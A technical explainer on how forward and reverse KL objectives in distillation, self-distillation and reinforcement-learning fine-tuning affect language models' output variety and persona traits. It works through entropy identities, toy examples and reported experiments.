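# Mode-seeking and mass-covering objectives in self-distillation and reinforcement learning, and what they do to a model's persona

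## The two divergences and the training methods that use them

Developers pretrain a large language model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it with example replies, rewards, or the output of another model. Fine-tuning makes models more useful but often less varied. When asked the same question a hundred times, a fine-tuned model gives its most common answers more often than it did before fine-tuning. This variety depends partly on whether the training objective is mode-seeking or mass-covering. A mode-seeking objective tends to concentrate the model on one or a few of the most probable outputs of the source it imitates, while a mass-covering objective tends to spread the model over everything that source might produce.

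The terms "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" come from statistics, where the textbook example is fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Researchers have borrowed them to explain why fine-tuned models produce less varied outputs, but there are other possible explanations. The reward may define a narrow target, so that even perfect training would produce a narrow model. Or a model that learns from its own samples may reinforce whatever it already produces most. The question also applies to a model's persona, the tone, values and habits that run through its replies, because some methods of shaping a persona train a model on text it wrote. If traits concentrate the way answers do, each round of such training could make a trait more common.

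### A model as a distribution over replies

A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the reply ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole reply:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

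For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over replies, and training moves probability from some replies to others. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, and Lambert (2026) uses the term this way throughout *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on fine-tuning.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

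The sum is over all replies y, and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A model that always gives the same reply has an entropy of 0, and a model that chooses evenly among n replies has an entropy of log n. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely replies that would have that entropy, so 1.39 nats corresponds to about four equally likely replies.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, compares two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping the two changes its value. That leaves two candidates for a training objective:

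Forward KL = KL(target || model) = Σ target(y) log [target(y) / model(y)]

Reverse KL = KL(model || target) = Σ model(y) log [model(y) / target(y)]

The factor at the front of each term determines which mismatches are penalized most. In forward KL, that factor is the target's probability, so the penalty is heavy when the model gives little probability to replies that the target produces. A reply that the target never produces has a weight of zero, and giving it probability raises the penalty only indirectly, by leaving less probability for other replies. In reverse KL, the factor is the model's own probability, so the penalty is heavy when the model produces replies that the target rarely does. A reply that the model has dropped adds no direct penalty, however common it is in the target. *E²-OPSD* (2026), a paper on self-distillation, describes the extreme cases in terms of tokens. Forward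 KL grows without limit as the model's probability for a token in the target goes to zero, and reverse KL does so as the target's probability for a token the model still uses goes to zero.

### An example with four replies

Suppose a prompt has four possible replies, two good and two bad, and the target gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49, with the good replies first and last. The student (the model in training) can only put nearly all its probability on the first reply or spread it evenly across all four.

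| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Student's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.57 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.60 | 1.27 | 1.39 |

All figures are in nats. Forward KL is lower for the uniform student, and reverse KL is lower for the student concentrated on a single reply. The concentrated student's forward KL is 1.57. The fourth reply, which the target gives 49 times as often as this student does, adds 0.49 × log 49, or 1.91, and the first reply subtracts 0.33. The uniform student's reverse KL is 1.27. This student gives each of the two bad replies 25 times as often as the target does, which adds 0.80 per reply, and the two good replies together subtract 0.34.

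Neither student closely matches the target, which has an entropy of 0.79 nats. The reverse-KL student has lost one of the two good answers, and half of the forward-KL student's replies are bad. A third student concentrated on the fourth reply would have the same reverse KL as the one in the table, so the divergence alone does not determine which good answer the student keeps.

This contrast depends on the student being limited to these shapes. If it could also take the shape (0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49), both divergences would be zero there and nowhere else. A student that can match the target exactly therefore has the same optimum under both. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and argues that the standard intuition holds only when the student is too inflexible to reach zero. *Divergence Controls Entropy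 in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) adds that a student already close to its target gets nearly the same update from either divergence. The choice of divergence therefore matters when the student cannot represent the target or starts far from it.

### Where the training methods fit

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest case, trains a model on prompts paired with good replies. It raises the probability of each reply by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log model(reply | prompt). This loss equals the forward KL from the data to the model plus the entropy of the data. The data do not change during training, so Lambert treats minimising the loss and minimising the forward KL as one objective. The model generates no replies during this training. The method needs only example replies, not their probabilities, so it cannot use reverse KL, whose formula contains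 the target's probabilities. The objective is mass-covering only relative to the data, so a model that faithfully covers a narrow set of replies will produce only a narrow range of replies.

Reinforcement learning replaces example replies with scores. The model writes a reply, a reward function scores it (a reward model fitted to human judgements, say, or a program that checks a mathematical answer), and an update makes high-scoring replies more probable. Unchecked, the process can end in repetition or nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, in most cases the model from which training started:

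maximise: average reward − β × KL(model || reference)

The weight β sets the strength of the regularisation, and a small β lets reward dominate. The penalty is a reverse KL with the reference model as its target. Developers estimate it on sampled text, from the difference between the log-probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the same tokens. Maximising the whole objective is also equivalent to minimising another reverse KL, whose target distribution is defined by the reward and the reference model together. These two reverse KLs are easy to mix up, and "RL uses reverse KL" can refer to either.

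Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at that same combined target without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Its data are pairs of replies to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and its loss is

−log σ( β log [model(chosen) / reference(chosen)] − β log [model(rejected) / reference(rejected)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The derivation assumes that the chance of someone preferring one reply to another depends on the difference between their rewards, and it then puts the model's log-ratio to the reference where the reward would stand. At the start of training the model and the reference coincide, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. DPO sits awkwardly in the forward-versus-reverse scheme, since what it minimises is a classification loss on a fixed set of pairs, often pairs that other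 models wrote. Only the gap between the two replies counts. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities tend to fall, the rejected reply's faster, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to replies that appear nowhere in the data.

Distillation trains a student to imitate a teacher, typically a larger model. In the classic form, the teacher supplies its full distribution over the next token at every position of a text, and the student minimises the forward KL to it. The full distribution carries more information than a single correct token. In a version that takes less compute, the teacher writes complete replies and the student is trained on them with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Either way, the student trains on text it did not write. In use, it has to continue its own text, and one odd token can lead it to a position unlike anything in training, where another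 error is more likely. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

On-policy distillation is a response to exposure bias. The student writes the reply, the teacher assigns probabilities to the next token at each position the student actually reached, and the student moves towards them. The usual divergence is reverse KL. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, show that its gradient at each position is that of reinforcement learning with a reward for every token:

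reward(token) = log teacher(token) − log student(token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the token's reward is +0.69. If the probabilities are swapped, the reward is −0.69. An ordinary reward function would instead give one score for the entire reply. On-policy distillation was part of the fine-tuning of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5.

In self-distillation, the same model serves as both teacher and student, but the teacher's copy sees extra context. This can be an additional instruction, a demonstration, or feedback on the student's attempt (*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, 2026). A persona description is one such instruction, and a student trained to match a teacher that sees it learns to reply without the description roughly as it would have replied with it. These methods rely on the fact that a model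 can sometimes judge a continuation better than it can produce one unaided (*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, 2026).

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give a version for tasks that return feedback:

1. The model answers a question several times.
2. The environment returns feedback on each answer, such as an error message, or supplies a successful answer from the same batch.
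3. The same model, now with that feedback in its prompt, computes how probable each token of the original answer would have been. It writes nothing new.
4. An update moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with it.

In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, the model had to write a function returning all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was that n should not be included. The re-scored answer differed from the original at only a few tokens, around the mistake. The teacher's probabilities stay fixed during the update, since otherwise the teacher could drift towards the student and ignore the feedback. The paper's formula uses reverse KL, but for stability they switched to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between forward and reverse KL. They also used a teacher that changes more slowly than the student. The choice of divergence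 matters because the extra context tends to make the teacher less varied.

### Who writes the text, and which divergence

Descriptions of these methods tend to pair on-policy training with reverse KL, and training on a teacher's text with forward KL. This pairing comes from the mathematics of KL over whole replies. The KL between two distributions over replies is a sum of KLs between next-token distributions, one per position, averaged over prefixes (the text so far) drawn from whichever distribution comes first in the formula. The prefixes therefore come from the target in forward KL and from the model in reverse KL.

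But nobody has to start from whole replies. Once the objective compares next-token distributions directly, a developer can choose who writes the prefixes and then choose, separately, how to compare the two distributions at each one. Zhao and colleagues and Zucchet and Linderman both argue for treating the choices as independent. There are four combinations:

| | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
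|---|---|---|
| **Teacher writes the text** | Classic distillation; supervised fine-tuning is its sampled version | A form of reinforcement learning from stored data |
| **Student writes the text** | Imitation learning with corrections at the positions the student reaches | On-policy distillation in its usual form |

Training on student-written text with forward KL is also an established practice. *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (2026) notes that recent on-policy methods often use it to reduce exposure bias. Zucchet and Linderman found that a well-known self-distillation paper by Shenfeld and colleagues reports reverse KL in the text but uses forward KL in its code. If a model has less variety after "on-policy distillation", one can't tell from that name alone whether the sampling or the divergence is responsible.

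When the student writes the training text, updating the student also changes which prefixes will come up later. Most implementations ignore this effect and treat the sampled text as fixed while they compute the update. Each token then gets credit only for its immediate agreement with the teacher, and none for its effect on the rest of the reply. The resulting update is not the true gradient of the whole-reply reverse KL, even in methods derived from that objective, so properties proved for the objective may not hold for these methods.

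### Measuring variety and measuring a trait

Token entropy is the measure of variety that takes the least compute. It is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at each position in a text, averaged over positions, replies and prompts. Training software can log it continuously. The result depends on whose text is used, so a comparison between two models needs either the same text for both or each model's own. Token entropy also reflects variety in wording, so a model that makes the same point in fifty phrasings can have a high token entropy even though its replies differ little in content.

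Semantic diversity is meant to catch that. One approach turns each reply into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and measures how far apart the vectors are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared this kind of measure with a count of distinct word sequences and found that meaning can converge while the wording stays as varied as before or becomes more varied. Another approach labels the replies. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), the researchers had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", labelled each story for attributes such as its location, and calculated the entropy of each attribute's labels. High location entropy means that the stories take place in many different places, but they could still be alike in other ways, such as all having happy endings.

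For tasks with checkable answers researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k depends on how much a model's attempts vary. A model that always solves the same half of a test's problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at both pass@1 and pass@10. A model that solves every problem half the time also scores 50% at pass@1, but 99.9% at pass@10. Putting an observed success rate into the formula above gives an estimate that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the usual correction, which takes n attempts with c successes and computes the chance that k attempts drawn from those n without replacement include a success. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, the formula above gives 41% and the corrected estimator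 gives 50%. A high pass@k is evidence about the current model, but according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), it neither predicts nor limits what the model can do after further training.

The persona measure is the trait rate, the share of a model's replies that show a given trait. A person or another model marks the trait as present or absent in each reply. Strength of expression needs a separate scale because mildly and harshly sarcastic replies count the same in the trait rate. Strength may also keep rising after the trait rate reaches 100%.

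The trait rate and the variety of the replies can change independently. For example, a model might answer a request for weekend plans with sixteen different, equally likely suggestions, eight of which include a joke. The trait rate for joking is then 50%, and the entropy over replies is log 16, or 2.77 nats. If training adds a joke to each of the other eight, the trait rate rises to 100% but the entropy stays at 2.77 nats, because the sixteen suggestions are still different and equally likely. If training instead removes the eight replies without jokes, the trait rate also rises to 100%, but the entropy falls to log 8, or 2.08 nats. The loss of 0.69 nats is a quarter of the 2.77 nats in this example, but it would be small for real replies, which would have an entropy of 60 nats at 200 tokens and 0.3 nats per token.

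The opposite case is as easy to construct. If only two of the sixteen suggestions remain, one with a joke and one without, the trait rate stays at 50% but most of the variety disappears. A persona can therefore come to appear in every reply while the replies stay varied in everything else, and a model can lose most of its variety with no apparent change in its persona.

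## First explanation: the direction of the divergence

The first explanation is that reverse KL narrows a model and that forward KL would have kept it broad. It comes from variational inference, a branch of statistics that approximates a complicated distribution with a simple one. Statisticians usually minimise reverse KL for this purpose because it is an average over the simple distribution, which is easy to sample from, whereas forward KL needs samples from the complicated one. Textbooks of the 2000s described mode-seeking as a side effect of that choice.

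Two methods from 2023 and 2024 applied the idea to language model distillation. MiniLLM trained a student with reverse KL on text the student wrote. The reasoning was that a small student cannot copy everything a large teacher does, and that forward KL would push it to spread probability over tokens the teacher rarely uses, so some concentration was desirable. Generalised knowledge distillation let developers choose any divergence between forward and reverse KL, and any mixture of student and teacher text.

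### Why a dropped answer tends to stay dropped

The argument against reverse KL is strongest when a prompt has several good answers and the model has almost stopped giving one of them. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, worked out how each divergence then moves a token's logit, the raw score that the model gives a token before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. The upward push is:

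Forward KL: target(token) − model(token)

Reverse KL: model(token) × ( log [target(token) / model(token)] + KL(model || target) )

In the earlier example with four replies, the concentrated student gave the fourth reply a probability of 0.01, and the target gave it 0.49. If the four replies are four tokens, the push on the fourth is 0.48 under forward KL and 0.045 under reverse KL, less than a tenth as strong. The reverse-KL push shrinks towards zero as the student's probability does. Under reverse KL, a student that can represent the target perfectly may therefore still take a very long time to recover an answer it has lost.

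In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to the penalty in reinforcement learning. They argue that a reverse-KL penalty makes the model lose variety faster, whereas a forward-KL penalty, computed on answers that the reference model wrote, keeps training the model on those answers. In their experiments, the model trained with reverse KL solved problems in a single style, while the one trained with forward KL used several.

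*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) extends the argument from the penalty to the reward. Maximising average reward plus α times the model's entropy is the same as minimising KL(model || target), where the target gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(reward / α). A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to a question and scores each one against the group's average. It has no entropy term, which corresponds to α shrinking to zero. The paper concludes that such training reinforces the first high-reward answer it finds and stops exploring. This conclusion does not follow from the direction of the KL alone, because as α shrinks, the target itself concentrates on the highest-reward answer, and forward KL to that target would give an equally narrow model.

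### The entropy identity for forward KL

Entropy gives a way to test the explanation. Zucchet and Linderman proved that at an optimum of forward KL,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + KL(teacher || student)

Each term is computed for the next token and averaged over the training contexts (the prompt plus the text so far). KL divergence is never negative, so the student's average entropy is at least as high as the teacher's. The excess equals the mismatch left after training.

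The proof uses a small rescaling of the output layer's weights. Multiplying them all by a number slightly above 1 scales up the logits and makes the model more confident in every context, while a number slightly below 1 makes it less confident. At an optimum, neither change can lower the loss to first order, which requires the student's average logit to be the same over tokens drawn from the student as over tokens drawn from the teacher. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a quantity shared by all tokens in that context, so the average of −log student(token) must also be the same for both sets of tokens. This average is the student's entropy over the student's tokens and the cross-entropy over the teacher's tokens, so the student's entropy must equal the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL.

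For example, suppose a student cannot tell two contexts apart and has to give both the same distribution over two tokens. The teacher's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) in one context and (0.5, 0.5) in the other, with an average entropy of 0.51 nats. The student minimizes forward KL by averaging the two distributions, which gives (0.7, 0.3) and an entropy of 0.61. The difference of 0.10 equals the remaining KL. In the second context the student is still more confident than the teacher, with an entropy of 0.61 against 0.69, because the identity constrains only the average. The identity holds in each context if the model can rescale its logits separately in each one.

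The proof assumes a softmax output layer and training that has reached its optimum. It holds even when the student is far from the teacher, and it holds regardless of who wrote the text as long as the contexts stay fixed.

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning also minimise a forward KL, with the source of the data as an implicit teacher. The right-hand side of the identity is then the training loss, so a fully trained model's entropy should equal its loss on its training data. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2, a family of models with published training data, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Entropy and loss matched closely on the data each model had last trained on. They also matched for the pretrained models on the fine-tuning data, which the theory does not guarantee. After fine-tuning, they no longer matched on the pretraining data. Entropy and loss also matched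 after pretraining in eight models from Pythia, another open family. A model that falls short of its data therefore tends to err by giving probability to text unlike the data, rather than by being overconfident.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the entropy of the OLMo 2 models on both kinds of data, despite its mass-covering objective. The identity compares a student with its teacher, not with the student before training, and the teacher here was a set of low-entropy fine-tuning examples.

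### When reverse KL does not narrow a model

Reverse KL has no matching identity. The rescaling argument bounds how much the student's log-probabilities vary from token to token, but it does not determine whether the student's entropy ends up above or below the teacher's.

To see what happens, Zucchet and Linderman built a toy language model, a single linear layer with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, and trained it to reproduce a different teacher distribution in each context. With only a few hundred contexts the student nearly matched the teacher, and the direction made almost no difference. With more contexts, forward KL raised the student's entropy above the teacher's and reverse KL lowered it. But when there were too many contexts for the layer to fit, or the teacher's distributions were too flat, reverse KL raised entropy as well. Rewriting the divergence helps to explain this:

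KL(model || target) = average of −log target(token) over the model's tokens − model's entropy

The first term favours tokens that are likely under the target, and the second favours high entropy. As the target flattens, the first term varies less between tokens and the second has more influence. The two-context example shows the same effect on a small scale. The best single distribution under reverse KL is (0.75, 0.25). Its entropy is 0.56 nats, below the 0.61 from forward KL but above the teacher's 0.51. In their experiments with real language models, Zucchet and Linderman never saw reverse KL raise average entropy, though they expect it to do so in some contexts.

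Both directions also give the same gradient, to first order, when the student is close to the teacher, meaning that the ratio of the two models' probabilities is near 1 for every token, including the rare ones. A low average KL does not guarantee this, because rare tokens contribute little to the average. In reinforcement learning, the model begins as a copy of the reference model, so the condition holds at the start. The direction of the penalty can only matter once the model has moved some distance away.

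Developers often use a mixture of the two divergences, and its effect depends on how long they train. Early in training, the toy student's entropy fell smoothly as the mixture moved from forward towards reverse KL. At convergence, it dropped abruptly at one point in that range. A mixture chosen in a short run could therefore produce a different entropy in a long one. A common shortcut, comparing the student and teacher on only the k most likely tokens, also changed entropy, by an amount that depended on which model selected those tokens and how the remaining probability was handled.

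### Separating the divergence from the sampling

Zucchet and Linderman varied the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the training text independently, to find out whether reverse KL or student-written text causes the low entropy of on-policy distillation. The student was the pretrained model Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and the teachers were three fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each teacher, they ran all four combinations of forward or reverse KL with student-written or teacher-written solutions to maths problems. Each of the twelve runs lasted 800 steps, and they computed the divergence over the full vocabulary at every position.

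Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and whether the text came from the student or the teacher. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of the divergence. The teacher's size made hardly any difference. The pattern was similar when the researchers measured entropy on a fixed set of teacher solutions, so it cannot be explained only by the students moving to contexts with higher or lower entropy.

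This is the most direct evidence for the first explanation, although each combination had only one run per teacher. The teacher-written text also over-represented problems that the teacher could solve concisely, because the researchers discarded the roughly one-third of solutions that did not reach a final answer within the length limit.

The effect on accuracy was less clear. With answers sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, forward KL reduced accuracy and reverse KL slightly improved it. At a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier, all twelve trained students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, above the untrained student's 42.9%. Much of the apparent drop in accuracy from forward KL may therefore come from its higher entropy, which leads to more wrong tokens being sampled over a long solution.

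Piskorz and colleagues ran a similar comparison with different models. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into a 1-billion-parameter one on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. They also varied the learning rate, and ran each setting three times. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. Forward KL scored 71–73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and depended heavily on the learning rate. Forward KL also improved pass@k more, which fits with broader coverage of possible answers. Student-written text did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task, with either divergence.

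### Forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain

If reverse KL causes the loss of variety, one remedy is to add forward KL at the positions where variety matters. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) starts by comparing next-token entropies on competition maths. The teacher, Qwen3-8B, had an entropy of at least 1 nat at 18.5% of positions, where there may be several reasonable ways to continue a solution. A student with 1.7 billion parameters, distilled from it with reverse KL, had entropy that high at only 6.8% of positions.

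Their method keeps the usual reverse-KL update on the student's own text. At the roughly 15–20% of positions where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8 nats, it adds a forward KL over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. Limiting the forward KL to those tokens avoids the old objection that it makes a small student copy the tail of the teacher's distribution.

Across six maths benchmarks, the method raised average pass@8 by 1.4 percentage points for a student with 0.6 billion parameters, 2.4 points with 1.7 billion and 5.1 points with 4 billion. Average accuracy per attempt rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points. On the hardest competition problems, the gap in pass@k widened as k increased, as one would expect if the student had kept more ways of solving them.

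Where the forward KL is added seems to matter, since adding it at a random fifth of positions gave worse results on most measures. So did an entropy bonus, which rewards uncertainty everywhere. The bonus kept overall entropy about as high, but it left the student further from the teacher at the positions where the teacher was uncertain. Reverse KL alone beat forward KL alone on five of eight measures, including two of the four pass@8 scores. These results support the claim that reverse KL loses useful alternatives, but not the stronger claim that forward KL is the better objective overall.

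### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Experiments in reinforcement learning are harder to interpret, because the reward and the divergence change the model at the same time. Li, Zhou and colleagues make the most detailed case for a mass-covering penalty, with a method called DPH-RL. Before training, the initial model answers each question eight times. Questions it gets right at least six times for Llama, or seven for Qwen, go into a mastered set, and the rest go into a harder set. On the harder set, the model trains on reward alone. On the mastered set, it trains only to stay close to the initial model, using forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence on the initial model's correct answers.

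They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL and then tested it on queries from the same benchmark, queries from a different one, and maths problems:

| | Same benchmark, pass@16 | Different SQL benchmark, pass@16 | Maths, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
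| DPH-RL with forward KL | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL with Jensen–Shannon | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

All figures are percentages, and k ranges from 8 to 64 in the maths tests. Li, Zhou and colleagues also report that models trained with reverse KL or no KL term could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before.

On the training benchmark, forward and reverse KL score almost the same. The large differences appear on other tasks, so the results are stronger evidence about forgetting than about variety within the trained task. Besides its direction, DPH-RL differs from an ordinary reverse-KL penalty in applying the penalty only to mastered questions and in training on stored correct answers, which makes it a form of rehearsal. Extending the Jensen–Shannon version to the full dataset raised pass@16 on the training benchmark to 76.6%, above the initial model's score, but lowered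 accuracy with the most likely answer to 57.4%, below the 58.5% from GRPO. Reverse KL can still raise pass@k. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths, average pass@k rose from 65.4% to 68.0% with reverse KL and to 70.4% with forward KL.

Li, Li and colleagues tested their method, DMPO, on problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, which have many valid solutions but few close to the best. DMPO assigns each answer in a sampled group a target share proportional to exp(reward / α) and adds a term to GRPO that moves the model's relative probabilities for those answers towards the target shares. The researchers scored solution quality relative to a conventional solver, counting invalid solutions as zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems, against 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% against 38.4% on problems with images. Accuracy on maths rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

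However, DMPO is weak evidence about the direction of the divergence. Its added term is a squared error, chosen for stability, instead of a forward KL. The researchers justify this by noting that the two behave alike when the distributions are close, but so do forward and reverse KL. A version with the Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 38.6% on the image problems, barely above GRPO. DMPO also had lower entropy than GRPO during training. The researchers read this as confident reasoning that still preserves different solutions, but by the entropy argument for forward KL, entropy should have been higher. The target shares cover only answers the current model has sampled, so the method cannot bring back a solution the model no longer produces.

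By contrast, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that reverse KL worked better for maths. Their method, FRPO, changes how GRPO applies the penalty. Because an early token affects every context that follows, FRPO penalises each token for the divergence at its own position and at all later ones. In a side experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they compared the two directions by pass@16 on six benchmarks. Reverse KL scored higher on five, including MATH500, a standard set of competition problems (84.8% to 75.6%). Forward KL scored higher on one of the hardest (18.9% to 11.8%). The divergence estimate in these runs is never negative, so it always acts as a penalty and pushes the model in the same direction. When the researchers subtracted an average penalty to offset this, reverse KL scored higher on four of the six, but its MATH500 score fell to 68.3%, below the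 75.2% for forward KL.

Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for maths. They agree with the first explanation about what forward KL does and disagree only about whether the effect is desirable. The result is still a problem for the explanation, because a model that keeps several approaches should score better on pass@16. But it may not be a clean test, because adding a forward-KL penalty to a reward does not give the gradient of a forward KL.

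In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) also report higher rewards with reverse-KL penalties, although they call them forward KL. Their method penalises divergence from both the initial model and the model's most recent version. On a helpfulness task, a judge model preferred the method's replies to the initial model's 88.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO already had a reverse-KL penalty towards the initial model, so the gain came from adding another penalty, not from the choice of direction.

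The final version of He and colleagues' method uses both directions of KL. They first derive the distribution that would maximise the objective, including its two reverse-KL penalties. They then fit the model to that distribution with forward KL, by supervised fine-tuning on the model's own samples with more weight on better replies. This version won 92.4% of comparisons on average across three tasks, against 85.2% for GRPO, and it trained more stably than reinforcement learning on the same objective.

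## Second explanation: the target that reward and reference model define

Comparisons of forward and reverse KL in reinforcement learning have given mixed results. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the KL matters less than the target distribution, which the reward, the reference model and β define together. They also argue that this target is already narrow at common settings.

### The optimum and the ratio of two replies

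Let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to reply y, π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it, and R(y) its reward. The usual objective, average reward minus β × KL(π || π_ref), is an average over the model's own replies:

average of R(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β × average of log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) ) ]

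The expression under π(y) is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1 over all replies. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π || π*). Training cannot change the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and this training minimises the reverse KL to it. The formula predates the argument about variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence and π* as the updated belief.

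Nobody can compute Z for a real model, since it sums over every possible reply. It cancels, however, in the ratio of two replies:

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β

The optimum keeps the reference model's log-ratio and adds the reward gap, magnified by 1/β.

### Three pairs of replies

Suppose the reference model finds two replies equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the higher-reward reply is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely as the other at the optimum. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it is e¹⁰⁰ times (about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times) as likely. A learned reward model rarely gives two replies exactly equal scores, so at this setting even a trivial difference can all but eliminate one of them.

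Now suppose that two replies have equal rewards and that the reference model produces one 15 times as often as the other. The reward term vanishes, so the ratio in the target stays at 15 to 1 whatever the value of β. Equal rewards are common in maths training, where a program usually gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. Lowering β makes incorrect answers rarer, but it doesn't change how often a rare correct answer appears relative to a common one.

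When two replies differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely at the optimum. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one reply had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at the optimum when β = 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.132.

| β | Ratio of the 0.75 reply to the 1.0 reply |
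|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 0.15 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.132 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 11 billion |

The simulated model's preference switched at a β between 0.1 and 0.15, as the formula predicts. A larger β keeps both replies, but it also keeps bad ones. At β = 0.5, a reply with a reward of 1 is only 7.4 times as likely as a reply with no reward, if both are equally likely under the reference model, and there are usually many more wrong replies than right ones.

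*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It argues that every reply the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but a reply with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

### Answers that are simply right or wrong

GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if every high-reward reply has a high probability. The 15-to-1 target is not multimodal by that definition, but it is no more lopsided than the reference model was. If narrowing means losing variety that the model had before, the formula predicts no narrowing among equally rewarded answers.

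Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works this out for rewards of 0 and 1. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its incorrect answers removed and the correct ones scaled up in proportion. If the reference model solves a problem in twenty ways, so does the filtered model. The share of correct answers at the optimum is

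q exp(1/β) / [1 − q + q exp(1/β)]

where q is the reference model's own share. For a target of 90% correct, β has to be 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. Without any penalty, the objective has no single optimum. A model that repeats one correct answer forever scores as well as one that uses all twenty.

Yet pass@k often falls after this kind of training. Dymetman's explanation is that a real model may be unable to represent the filtered model. A model that writes token by token can easily repeat one correct answer, but to produce all of them in the right proportions, it must coordinate its probabilities at every point where the answers diverge. When β is small, a slightly higher share of correct answers outweighs any loss of variety, so the best distribution the model can represent may be very narrow.

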